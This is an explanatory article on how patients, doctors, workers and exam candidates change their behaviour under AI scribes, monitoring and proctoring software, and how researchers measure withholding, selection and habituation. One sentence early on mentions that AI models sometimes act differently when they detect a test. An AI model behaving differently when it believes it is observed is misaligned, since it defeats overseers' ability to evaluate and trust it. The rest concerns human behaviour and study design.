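# How people change their behaviour when an AI is listening or reviewing, and what this does to the data

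## How an AI listener or reviewer can change behaviour

People sometimes change what they say and do when they know that software is recording, monitoring or scoring them. The data the software collects, from medical notes to exam footage, then include these changes, so anyone who uses the data later has to judge how closely they reflect ordinary behaviour.

An AI listener can change what both patient and doctor say during a visit. For example, a family doctor's phone is recording so that software can draft the medical note. The patient has come about a sore knee and had also meant to mention a sexual health worry, but leaves it out because of the recording. While bending the knee, the doctor says aloud which knee it is, where it hurts and which signs of injury are absent, because the phone is recording only sound. The note therefore omits the patient's worry and draws on several sentences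 the doctor would not otherwise have said.

The scene is invented, but doctors report both parts of it. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used such software and shadowed five of them at work. Seven described patients whose openness seemed to depend on whether the software was on, but this was the doctors' suspicion, and nobody measured what the patients kept back. Fourteen said the software missed unspoken communication, such as a patient pointing to a sore spot.

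Reactivity is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that one is under observation. An AI observer is a system that records, monitors or scores people who know, or believe, that it is doing so. The definition includes belief because people can react only to what they think is there. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, a construction company's operations manager said she tracked company vehicles by GPS and kept this from her workers to spare them anxiety. If the workers suspected nothing, they had nothing to react to. People who wrongly think a camera is on, however, may behave just as if it were. Reactivity is judged against the unobserved baseline, which is what the same people would have said or done with no observer beyond those normally present. In a medical consultation, for example, the baseline includes the doctor but not the AI software.

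AI models also sometimes act differently when they detect a test, but the subject here is people.

### The Hawthorne effect

Researchers often call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting there to see whether better light raised output. In the textbook account, output rose with every change, even when the light grew dimmer, and later writers attributed this to the attention the workers were getting. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) traces the name to a 1953 methodology textbook.

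For decades, scholars thought the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments were lost. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and published the first formal analysis in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). They did not find the famous pattern. Output jumped on the Mondays when the engineers changed the lamps, but it jumped in the same way on Mondays when they changed nothing. In the second round of experiments, output also rose in a room that was no longer taking part. There was some weaker evidence of an effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent above its earlier level while experiments were under way, though this difference vanished when Levitt and List compared only days from the same room and month. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in the lamps than to changes in daylight, which they knew the experimenters did not control.

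Observation may still change behaviour, even though the original evidence is weak. McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 later studies designed to test for such an effect, nearly all in health research, and 12 found at least some statistically significant change in behaviour. Across the eight studies of people who were under direct observation or knew that researchers were studying them, the pooled odds of the behaviour were 1.21 times those in the comparison condition, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.41. But the tasks and methods differed so widely that McCambridge and colleagues urged caution with the pooled figures and doubted that there is any single Hawthorne effect. This literature therefore provides no standard correction for data collected with an AI observer.

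### What the systems capture, and who sees it

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the process in stages. A microphone picks up the sound, and the device converts it into digital data. Speech recognition turns the data into a transcript, and further processing tries to identify who said what. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript and formatting instructions. Each stage works only on the output of the one before, so a finding that nobody says aloud cannot reach the draft. The clinician then corrects and signs the draft, which usually arrived in under a minute in the pilot that Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) describe in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*. Vendors or health systems may also keep the audio, the transcript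 and earlier drafts.

Workplace monitoring software collects a wider range of data. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a summary of 217 public comments by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists keystrokes, mouse movements, screenshots, texts and browser history among the data employers collect from office staff. Employers may also monitor drivers with cameras and location tracking, and warehouse workers with scanners. Managers usually review the data. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that college administrators read an adjunct professor's comments on students' personal essays, and that managers tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients.

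In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nine monitoring platforms and found that all nine passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies, including Facebook and Google. Only two of the nine named any recipients in their public documents, and those lists were incomplete. The traffic they traced consisted of identifiers and technical details, such as IP addresses and pages visited, rather than screenshots, but a worker has little means of knowing which is being shared.

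Proctoring software watches exam candidates by webcam, microphone or screen and flags suspected cheating. Developers can train it on thousands of videos to pick out eye and head movements that seem to go with misconduct, such as repeated glances away from the screen, according to *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020), a paper on the ethics of these products. An authorised person then reviews the flags, during the exam or afterwards. At Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, flags from one such product, Honorlock, go to the instructor, and some bring a live proctor into the session (*Honorlock Online Proctoring*). The University of Iowa's *Student privacy in virtual proctoring* tells students that appropriate school staff can see their data and that key staff at the vendor have access if needed. Proctoring is meant to deter cheating by making candidates aware of the observer, as Scherrer,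 Petry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*.

AI can also check a decision after a person has made it. This is called algorithmic review, and it may expose or reverse the decision, as when ball-tracking in tennis overturns a line judge's call. Under such review, the decision-maker may behave differently.

### Four responses and the beliefs behind them

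Withholding means leaving out something true that one would have said unobserved, in the belief that someone may see it later. One of the Toronto doctors recalled a patient with a very sensitive problem who refused the recording even after the doctor promised to delete it. The doctor thought the patient did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". In a survey for *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) collected 1,330 written concerns from patients at an academic medical centre before it introduced a scribe. Privacy and security made up 15 per cent of these concerns, and dislike of being recorded 13 per cent. These are stated attitudes, and a patient who dislikes recording may still say everything. The evidence from workplaces is no firmer. Commenters told GAO that some monitored workers had become more hesitant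 to raise problems because they feared employers would use their digital activity against them. Withholding is also hard to find in a dataset because the data do not show what people left unsaid.

Self-presentation means emphasising the traits one believes the observer rewards. A job applicant who guesses that the software values analytical skill may emphasise analysis and play down warmth, which changes the answers even if the guess is wrong. A researcher told GAO about cruder tactics among office workers, who take on meaningless tasks to look productive or jiggle the mouse so that monitoring software registers activity. In GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025), another researcher describes call-centre software that could penalise workers for not sounding cheerful, even on calls where cheerfulness is out of place. Workers who know about this scoring have a reason to sound cheerful even with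 a grieving customer.

The jiggled mouse also produces a label error, a mismatch between a record and the fact people take it to represent. The log shows activity, which the employer reads as work. Label errors can also occur without any reactivity. One of the Toronto doctors saw a patient who behaved normally and mentioned heartburn in passing, but the draft note listed heartburn as the primary diagnosis.

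People also adjust how they speak so that the machine records what they mean, because they believe anything it cannot hear is lost. Several clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described naming the body part aloud when a patient points to it. They do this for accuracy, and it may well improve the record, but it also makes the recording less typical of how doctors and patients talk to each other.

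The fourth response is teaching. Someone who knows that a model will learn from their choices may choose as they would like the model to choose. For instance, they may turn down an unfair split of money so that the model learns to be fair. People can do this without fearing a reader or hoping for a good score, so a promise of anonymity would not remove the effect. The resulting data reflect how people want the model to behave, which may differ from how they would behave if nothing were learning from them.

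Habituation, the weakening of reactivity as people get used to the observer, may not affect all four equally. A patient may stop thinking about the recording by the third visit, while a doctor may get better at speaking so that the scribe picks things up. Much of the testimony comes from early use, since 12 of the 17 Toronto doctors had used a scribe for less than six months. Patients who see the doctor only once or twice a year take even longer to get used to it.

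### Selection

Selection is a change in the data caused by who agrees to be observed or which occasions are observed, and it can happen even if nobody behaves differently. One Toronto doctor often does not mention the AI scribe at very sensitive appointments if the patient has not encountered it before. A clinician in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* (2026) would probably leave it off for patients with delusions about devices listening to them. Notes drafted by the software will then include few such visits, and an analyst who counted sensitive topics in them could wrongly conclude that patients had become less willing to talk about them. Another clinician in the same study at first avoided asking some patients with eating disorders about using the scribe, expecting them to be less open, but later found that it "hasn't been a barrier". This is one clinician's impression,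 but it shows how visits can be missing from a dataset because clinicians fear that patients will withhold information, whether or not patients actually do.

Scherrer and colleagues designed an experiment that can separate the effect of being recorded from differences between people who accept a webcam and people who refuse one. They gave three groups an online intelligence test for a fixed payment. People in the first two groups had agreed to webcam recording and were randomly assigned to be recorded (74 people) or not (75). The third group, 77 people, had refused the webcam. Proctoring had no significant overall effect on scores. The recorded group scored significantly higher than the refusers on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with varied ideas, but because the refusers had chosen their own condition, that gap may reflect existing differences between the groups.

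Some researchers count selection as part of the Hawthorne effect, as in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022). When repairing a dataset, it is better to keep the two separate, because putting people at ease may reduce withholding but cannot restore visits that nobody recorded.

### Whether an AI changes more than a person would

Human observers cause reactivity too. *Pursuit of Digital Innovation in Psychiatric Data Handling Practices in Ireland* (2025) reports psychiatrists' accounts that some patients grow uncomfortable and share less when they watch the clinician taking notes. Recording without AI raises the same concern. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* (Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) cautions that filming a conversation about the end of life might affect what the patient chooses to talk about. The AI-specific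 effect is the difference between behaviour under an AI observer and behaviour under a human observer doing the same job, so it excludes patients who would have kept just as quiet in front of a human scribe.

People may react more to an AI than to a human observer, for three reasons. First, a human scribe's memory fades, but stored audio and transcripts can persist outside the medical record and, as Kuhn notes, become relevant in litigation. Second, software can score every call, while a supervisor can listen to only a few a day. Third, it is harder to know who will see the data. One Toronto doctor could not confidently answer patients' questions about where the data went and who had access, and stakeholders told GAO that workers often don't know this about their employers' tools either.

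The main reason to expect less change in behaviour is that software is not a person. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that replacing a human scribe can improve comfort and privacy in intimate examinations, for example in dermatology and venereology, because one fewer person is in the room. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument holds only where a human scribe would otherwise have been present. Most family doctors wrote their own notes, so for their patients the software is an extra listener. The patient who did not want "somebody else" forming an opinion seems to have seen it that way, according to the doctor.

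An AI could therefore lead people to withhold either more or less than they would with a human. Its effect on how people speak is easier to predict. Huang and colleagues observe that a human scribe can see where the patient is pointing and can ask when something is unclear. A doctor working with a human scribe therefore has much less need to say "medial left knee" out loud.

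## Choosing a comparison and measuring the change

To measure reactivity, researchers must first decide what to compare the observed behaviour with. For a heavy drinker at one appointment, Y could be 1 if the patient tells the doctor about the drinking and 0 if not. Y(none) is that patient's value with only the doctor present, Y(human) is the value with a human scribe also in the room, and Y(AI) is the value with an ambient scribe recording. Y can also be a quantity, such as the length of a call or how often a nurse cleans her hands. The appointment happens only once, so researchers cannot observe all three values and instead estimate averages from different people or occasions.

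Y(AI) minus Y(none) is the total change that the AI observer causes. Y(AI) minus Y(human) is the AI-specific effect. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that 80 of 100 heavy drinkers would disclose their drinking to a doctor in private, 50 with a human scribe present and 60 with an ambient AI scribe on. The AI scribe then reduces disclosures by 20 compared with a private consultation but increases them by 10 compared with a human scribe.

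A researcher who wants to learn from recordings how patients ordinarily talk needs Y(AI) minus Y(none). So does a clinic that is thinking of buying the software and whose doctors have always written their own notes. A hospital choosing between human scribes and the software needs Y(AI) minus Y(human), as does anyone arguing for rules that would cover AI observers but not human ones.

Y(human) also depends on who the human is. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, report that staff in a German intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the required occasions when a trained student watched them. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years. So the useful comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job. A call centre choosing between a supervisor and software will want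 to include the difference in how many calls each covers, while a psychologist testing whether people react to a machine as such needs to hold that number constant.

### Randomising what people know

The most direct way to isolate the effect of awareness is to record everyone and choose at random who knows. Pringle and Stewart-Evans (1990) did this with four general practitioners, two of whom had never filmed their consultations. Over a month, an unobtrusively placed camera in each consulting room filmed five randomly selected sessions that the doctor knew about and five that the doctor did not. They compared the share of time spent on 27 kinds of activity, and only the doctor's exploration of the patient's own ideas, which took up little time anyway, differed significantly. The length of consultations and the number of problems dealt with did not differ significantly.

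Even the one difference may be due to chance. If awareness changed nothing, 27 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce between one and two false positives on average.

But four doctors are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Sessions by the same doctor resemble each other, so for a conclusion about doctors in general the sample size is closer to four than to forty. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, that agreement alone would not have been significant, because it would happen by chance one time in eight if each doctor were equally likely to change either way. Averaging the changes helps little. If filming lengthened consultations by one minute on average, with a standard deviation of one minute between doctors, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of one minute from four doctors would run from about −0.6 to 2.6 minutes. This includes zero,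 so a real effect would not be significant. The doctors may also have been on their guard in all ten sessions, since they had agreed to take part and the camera stayed in the room.

The study is even less informative about patients. Pringle and Stewart-Evans varied what the doctors knew, so a patient who kept quiet about drinking in both kinds of session would not have affected the result. Patients may also fear that a secret will get out, whereas doctors may fear criticism of the consultation. Campbell, Sullivan and Murray (1995) nevertheless wrote that a video camera "does not alter doctors' behaviour", a stronger claim than a study of four doctors can support. In their own study, patients were equally satisfied with and without video, but satisfied patients may still have left something out.

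Repeating the design with patients would mean recording some of them without their knowledge, which few ethics committees would accept. Researchers could more realistically choose at random which visits to record, tell every patient truthfully whether the recorder is on, and measure what patients disclosed by some means other than the recording.

### Randomising the label

To estimate the AI-specific effect, researchers can tell a random half of the participants that an AI will judge their work and the other half that a person will, and otherwise treat both groups identically. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must then come from what they were told. The captioning experiment described in the section on employees used this design.

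This design can't estimate Y(none) unless a third group works without an evaluator. It also leaves out much of what distinguishes real systems, such as stored audio or the scoring of every call, unless the instructions mention it. Some participants may not believe the label, which would shrink the gap, so it is worth asking them afterwards who they thought was judging.

### Using an independent record

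Organisations that cannot randomise often compare behaviour before and after they introduce a system. This requires a separate record of what happened in both periods, such as Hawk-Eye's ball-tracking data for line calls in tennis. Medical notes cannot serve as that record for an AI scribe, because the scribe changes how the notes are written. If more notes mention alcohol after doctors start using the scribe, patients may be disclosing more, or the software may be including remarks that doctors used to leave out.

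The size of the measured change can depend on which records are used for comparison. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research on primary care in poorer countries, describes several attempts to measure how much clinicians improve when researchers watch them. One compared observed consultations with visits by standardised patients, who are people trained to play a patient. Quality was higher under observation by a median of 16.4 percentage points, but the gap on individual indicators ranged from −1.7 to 61.1. Another used medical records to compare observed and unobserved consultations and reported a negligible effect, but it also found that the records had low specificity, meaning that they often listed care that clinicians had not given. Such records would look good whether or not anyone was watching, so they could hide a real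 difference.

Deaths are harder to misrecord. *Why the ‘Hawthone effect’ matters when covering medical studies*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a 2017 study of unannounced inspections at US hospitals. Patient mortality was significantly lower in inspection weeks, especially at major teaching hospitals. This suggests that staff changed something that affected patients' survival, though mortality figures cannot show what.

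A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time, such as staffing or the season. Alternating repeatedly between observed and unobserved periods for the same people reduces this problem. Rahe and colleagues used this method over several weeks, with hand-rub dispensers that recorded every use and sent the data over Wi-Fi. A student watched openly on ten mornings, with at least one unobserved weekday between sessions. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour on observed mornings and 2.6 times on the others.

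Rahe and colleagues used the dispenser counts to correct the 70 per cent that the student had recorded. They cut it by 24 per cent to get an unobserved rate of about 53 per cent. But 2.6 is a third lower than 3.9, and cutting 70 per cent by a third gives about 47 per cent. Both estimates assume that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on unobserved mornings as on observed ones.

The behaviour in the "off" periods must also be free of the observer's influence. Staff in the rooms next to the observed ones used the dispensers 3.1 times per patient per hour, which suggests that some of the effect spilled over. With an ambient scribe, habit is the more likely problem. A doctor who has learned to say findings aloud may keep doing so when the software is off, which would make those consultations a poor stand-in for Y(none).

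### Asking people

Surveys are the cheapest design, but they measure behaviour least directly. A patient who ticks "I would hold back if an AI were recording" is only stating an intention. A report after the visit that "I held back" is closer to behaviour, but it still depends on memory and candour. *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?* (Cox and Fritz, 2022), a guide to studying how doctors and patients communicate, stresses that questionnaires alone capture only reported behaviour, and that people may report what sounds good.

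Researchers can improve a survey by randomly assigning respondents to versions of a scenario with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. They can then attribute differences between the groups to the version each group saw, but the survey measures only what people say they would do. Its results can still show which topics and which patients to include in a study of real consultations.

### Human auditors, counting devices and cameras

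Hand hygiene offers some of the best measurements of reactivity from before AI, because dispensers can count uses whether or not anyone is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) studied two hospital units over eight months, using an electronic system that logged every use of soap or hand rub and tracked the hospital's human auditors. Dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.07 for the same dispensers in the previous week and 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The rate was still 1.50 in the last few minutes before the auditors arrived, so the rise came after their arrival. The rate inside patient rooms did not change significantly.

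*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, quotes the figures 3.75 and 1.48 as evidence that observation changes clinical behaviour. It credits them to the wrong study and does not mention that the observers were people walking the corridors. The figures show that Y(human) differed from Y(none) for one visible and well-understood task, but they include no estimate of Y(AI).

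*Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015), the study that De Masi and colleagues cite, reports that staff in a German intensive care unit cleaned their hands 21 times an hour while a medical student sat in the room and 8 times an hour during the rest of the shift. Hagel and colleagues could not rule out that the workload differed between those hours. Staff also knew that the hospital was using the dispensers to monitor them, so 8 times an hour is their rate under a counting device, and their rate without any monitoring is unknown.

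*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, also lacks a measurement of Y(none). An electronic system measured compliance at 70.6 per cent while human observers were also present. An enhanced version running round the clock without them measured 40.3 per cent. The study concludes that electronic monitoring can markedly reduce the Hawthorne effect. But some of the difference may come from the night hours, and without Y(none) nobody can tell how much staff still reacted to the device.

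No single correction factor works even for hand hygiene alone. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites earlier comparisons in which the compliance rates recorded by open and secret observers differed by 7 to 34 percentage points. Hagel and colleagues warn against simply dividing observed rates by three, because the effect varies with how well staff comply to begin with.

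Most of the evidence on cameras is self-reported. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies published up to 2022. Across the nine they could pool, 15 per cent of participants said they had changed their behaviour because of the camera (95% confidence interval 8 to 23 per cent). Only six of the 28 studies used an objective measure, and their results were mixed. For example, doctors took a different amount of time over part of a colonoscopy when a camera was on, but staff putting on protective equipment made errors at much the same rate with or without one.

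Herath and colleagues suggest that cameras provoke much less reactivity than human observers, comparing their figure of 15 per cent with 42.2 per cent for people under direct observation. They advise caution with this comparison, and a lot is needed, because the 15 per cent counts people who reported a change, while the 42.2 per cent comes from objective measures such as hand hygiene. The gap could be due to the measure or the task as easily as the type of observer.

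### Habituation

*Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, studied how long an auditor's effect lasted on two hospital wards. Staff cleaned their hands about two and a half times as often in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase disappeared within an hour after the auditor left. In the German unit that Rahe and colleagues studied, the increase ended as soon as the student left. Both results describe behaviour after observation stops, so a test for habituation would have to measure behaviour while the observer is still present.

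In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients of clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania, some seen before a research team arrived to watch the clinicians and some seen after. The quality of care that patients described was steady before the team arrived, jumped by 13 percentage points on its arrival and then declined. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, it had nearly returned to its earlier level. If doctors got used to an ambient scribe as quickly, they might do so on the first day, while each patient was still meeting it for the first time. But a visiting researcher leaves, and a scribe produces a permanent record, so doctors may not get used to a scribe at the same pace.

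The evidence for cameras is weaker. Six of the studies that Herath and colleagues reviewed reported that people became more comfortable or reacted less over time, but all six relied on participants' own accounts. Pringle and Stewart-Evans compared the start and end of their month and found four significant differences in 108 comparisons, fewer than expected by chance. They therefore found no sign of habituation, but the doctors had shown no clear reaction that could fade.

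A steady rate over time does not rule out reactivity. *Identification and Characterization of Biosecurity Breaches on Poultry Farms*, a Dutch study, filmed farms for at least four weeks. Breaches of hygiene rules were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, and the study took this as a sign that the cameras had no effect. But the rate would also have been steady if the cameras had made farmers more careful throughout, or if farmers had got used to them within the first few days. Only a measurement without cameras could distinguish between these explanations.

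### Separating selection from withholding

All these comparisons can go wrong if the people observed differ from the rest. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 drink heavily, and 80 per cent of the heavy drinkers would tell the doctor so if nobody were recording. The clinic introduces an ambient scribe. Fifty patients decline it, including 30 heavy drinkers. Of the 170 heavy drinkers who accept, 60 per cent tell the doctor.

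| Patients | Number | Heavy drinkers | Heavy drinkers who disclose | Share of all patients in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, scribe off | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 16.0% |
| Those who accept the scribe, scribe off | 950 | 170 | 136 | 14.3% |
| Those who accept the scribe, scribe on | 950 | 170 | 102 | 10.7% |

Disclosure falls by 5.3 percentage points, from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent. Selection accounts for the first 1.7 points, lowering the rate to 14.3 per cent, because heavy drinkers were more likely to decline the scribe. Withholding accounts for the other 3.6. The clinic's recordings show only the 10.7 per cent rate, and putting patients at ease could at best raise it to 14.3 per cent. Since 20 per cent of the patients actually drink heavily, even a perfect correction for the scribe would give an estimate of 16 per cent, which is four points too low.

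The split assumes that heavy drinkers who decline would have been as open as the others. If only half of the 30 would have told the doctor, while the overall figure stayed at 80 per cent, selection would account for 0.7 points and withholding for 4.5. The total would be the same, but the clinic would have more to gain from reassuring patients and less from recruiting the ones who decline.

To estimate all three rows, the clinic could ask every patient for consent, randomly switch the scribe on or off for those who agree, and tell them which it is. Scherrer and colleagues divided their webcam participants in this way. After the visit, an anonymous question to all patients, including those who declined, would show who had told the doctor about their drinking. Comparing "on" with "off" among those who agreed gives the amount of withholding, and adding the decliners to the "off" group in the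 right proportion gives the 16.0 per cent.

Detecting a fall from 14.3 to 10.7 per cent takes roughly 1,300 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. If the clinic can identify the heavy drinkers independently, it can look for the fall from 80 to 60 per cent among them, which takes only about 80 heavy drinkers in each group. About 450 patients would include that many.

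Without randomisation, analysts have to adjust for the differences they know about. Henry, Jerant and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of threats to research validity introduced by audio recording clinic visits*, used data on 867 visits from a trial about depression, in which audio recording was optional and took place at 39 per cent of visits. Patients at recorded visits reported discussing more symptoms of depression and were more likely to say that the diagnosis had come up. Recording might have made them more open, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The odds of consenting to recording were about twice as high for white patients, and clinicians in academic practices were more willing to be recorded. Once Henry and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, no significant difference remained in what patients reported.

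They also weighted each visit by the estimated probability of recording, so that patients who resembled the other group counted for more, and again found no significant effect. Neither method can adjust for a characteristic that nobody measured, such as having a secret to keep. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* reports a pooled odds ratio of 1.80 for observational studies and 1.08 for randomised trials, where the confidence interval included no effect. The studies measured different things, so design may not explain the whole gap, but one of the five observational studies compared people who had consented with people who had not, so its result mixes differences between those groups with any reaction to being studied.

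Studies can lose participants at more than one step. For *The 'One in a Million' study*, an archive of filmed consultations in the west of England, 334 of 421 eligible patients agreed to take part, and 300 of those agreed to let other researchers use the material. The archive therefore offers other researchers data on at most 71 per cent of the eligible patients. How much that matters depends on why the others refused. Earlier research cited by Henry and colleagues found that patients with sensitive problems, such as mental or sexual health concerns, were less willing to be recorded.

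## Medical consultations recorded by AI scribes

Researchers have often asked patients what they would withhold from an AI scribe, but have rarely measured their actual behaviour. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients of NYU Langone, a New York health system, who said a doctor had already used the software at one of their visits. Of these patients, 35.0 per cent said they would censor themselves if a doctor used it while they were discussing mental health, 40.8 per cent if they were discussing sexual health and 51.5 per cent if they were discussing illicit activity. For a routine physical examination, 63.1 per cent expected to behave as usual.

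These percentages measure intentions, and the share of patients who actually withhold something could be very different. A patient who has never taken an illegal drug can truthfully say they would keep quiet about drug use, but has none to hide. Another may already hide drug use from the doctor, with or without a recording. The survey also did not compare the software with an ordinary visit or a human scribe, so it shows neither the total change nor the effect specific to AI. If an analyst found drug use in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, the survey would not justify dividing by 0.485, the share who did not expect to censor themselves, to estimate that about 41 patients would have mentioned it in private.

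The sample was also small and unusual. Lawrence and colleagues recruited the patients through a research app and paid them $30 each. The patients' average age was 37, and 82 per cent had a college or postgraduate education. With 103 people, sampling error alone means the true figure behind the 51.5 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 61 per cent. The ranking of topics is more useful than the percentages, because the same people answered about all of them. Fear of the law may be one reason illicit activity came top, since 77.7 per cent wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

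Patients can be generally comfortable with an AI scribe and still plan to hide things from it. Of the 103 patients, 77 said they were comfortable or very comfortable with their doctor using one, and 53 said they would censor themselves about illicit activity. At least 27 must have given both answers, and a clinic that asked only about comfort would not learn that they planned to censor themselves.

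Interviews after real visits were more reassuring. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, interviewed 48 patients in the Netherlands whose family doctors were trying out a scribe. Most thought it could make it harder for patients to raise subjects such as domestic violence, addiction or sexually transmitted infections, but when asked, most said they had not felt inhibited themselves. A few already found psychological problems hard to talk about and thought the scribe might make it slightly harder.

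These interviews are closer to evidence of behaviour than the New York survey, but they still rely on self-report. Most of the patients had not noticed the microphone or the software during the consultation, so they had little to react to. The interviews were also recorded and transcribed with Microsoft Teams. Patients who dislike software listening to them therefore had a reason to decline, and those who accepted may not have wanted to reveal anything they had held back in the recorded consultation.

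### Why so few patients refuse

Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate below 0.5 per cent for AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses. Clinics there told patients about the software in a standard way, such as by a sign or a spoken explanation. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), fewer than 10 per cent declined, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Unlike the survey answers, these figures measure what patients did, but only whether they let the software run. Patients who let it run could still leave something out.

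Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients and five refuse. Those who accept include 40 who use illegal drugs and would have told the doctor in private, but 15 of them decide not to mention it. The refusal rate is 0.5 per cent, as at Kaiser, but the recordings are missing more than a third of these disclosures.

Keeping quiet about something is also easier than refusing to be recorded. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York doctors asked. A refusal may suggest that the patient has something to hide, while nobody notices an omission. Medical Economics reports that only about two-thirds of Kaiser patients in a survey were comfortable with the technology. If these patients were typical, many people accepted it without being comfortable with it.

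Patients usually have to decide whether to allow an AI scribe before they know where the conversation will go, and some change their minds. One Toronto doctor told Huang and colleagues about a patient who agreed to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off. The doctor said this usually happens when patients are in a vulnerable and stressful situation. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a reader who wrote in had agreed to a scribe and only afterwards felt "a little freaked out". If that reader starts to hold things back, it will be at the next visit, when the clinic's records will still show consent.

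Other patients may not know there is anything to refuse. AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*, from the American organisation for older people, reports that only 9 per cent of adults aged 50 and over say a provider has ever explained that AI is part of their care, and 19 per cent believe that their providers use it. If patients have missed a sign on the wall, a low refusal rate is not evidence of what they want. They may speak candidly while unaware of the recording, but patients could become more guarded as more of them find out. An analyst comparing transcripts from several years might then find less talk of drinking even if patients drank just as much.

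A low refusal rate limits one source of selection. If 0.5 per cent of patients refuse, their absence can shift the frequency of any topic by at most about half a percentage point. That matters little for a common topic such as back pain but could matter a lot for a rare one. If 20 of 1,000 visits involve drug use and all five refusals come from those visits, a quarter of the drug-use visits go unrecorded.

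Several widely read summaries make it sound better established than it is that patients withhold information when an AI scribe is used. According to Medical Economics, Seuren, Williams and Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh screened 1,333 search results for their review and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical. The university's own account, *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, reports that patients "may be hesitant to reveal sensitive information" when they know that AI is processing the consultation. In epocrates' digest for clinicians, *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), this became "An AI scribe changes what patients tell you." But Seuren and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and perspectives, so the review's support for withholding is mostly what other writers expect to happen.

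The article described in Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* likewise argues that feeling under surveillance may inhibit patients, and offers no measurements. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, more cautiously presents possible harms as hypotheses to test. It lists effects on communication between patients and clinicians among the things evaluations have not measured.

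### What doctors say aloud and what they write down later

Huang and colleagues shadowed five of the 17 doctors in their study and several times saw them narrate what they were doing and finding, especially during physical examinations. The researchers left the room whenever a doctor decided not to use the scribe, so they could not compare recorded visits with unrecorded ones. The evidence that doctors narrated for the software's benefit therefore comes from the doctors' own accounts.

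Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, describes the same habit in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. When listening to the carotid artery in a patient's neck, Capalongo might now mention hearing no "bruit", a murmur that can be a sign of atherosclerosis. Patients have replied that they never knew why a doctor would listen there. The software has then changed what both people say, because the patient is responding to a remark that the doctor used to make only in writing.

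Some doctors also coach patients. One in Toronto tells those who point to a pain, "You have to tell me where 'here' is". A linguist using these recordings to study how people describe pain would find more named body parts than in ordinary consultations, and some patients would have named them only because the doctor asked.

Psychiatrists have a harder problem because much of what they need to record is the patient's manner. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups in Dubai with eight psychiatrists and four actors after a set of simulated consultations. One psychiatrist recalled saying "I can see that you're fidgeting" so that the software would capture it. A real patient who hears this may stop fidgeting or start explaining it. The study cannot show whether patients would withhold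 anything, because the actors were playing parts and had no secrets of their own to protect.

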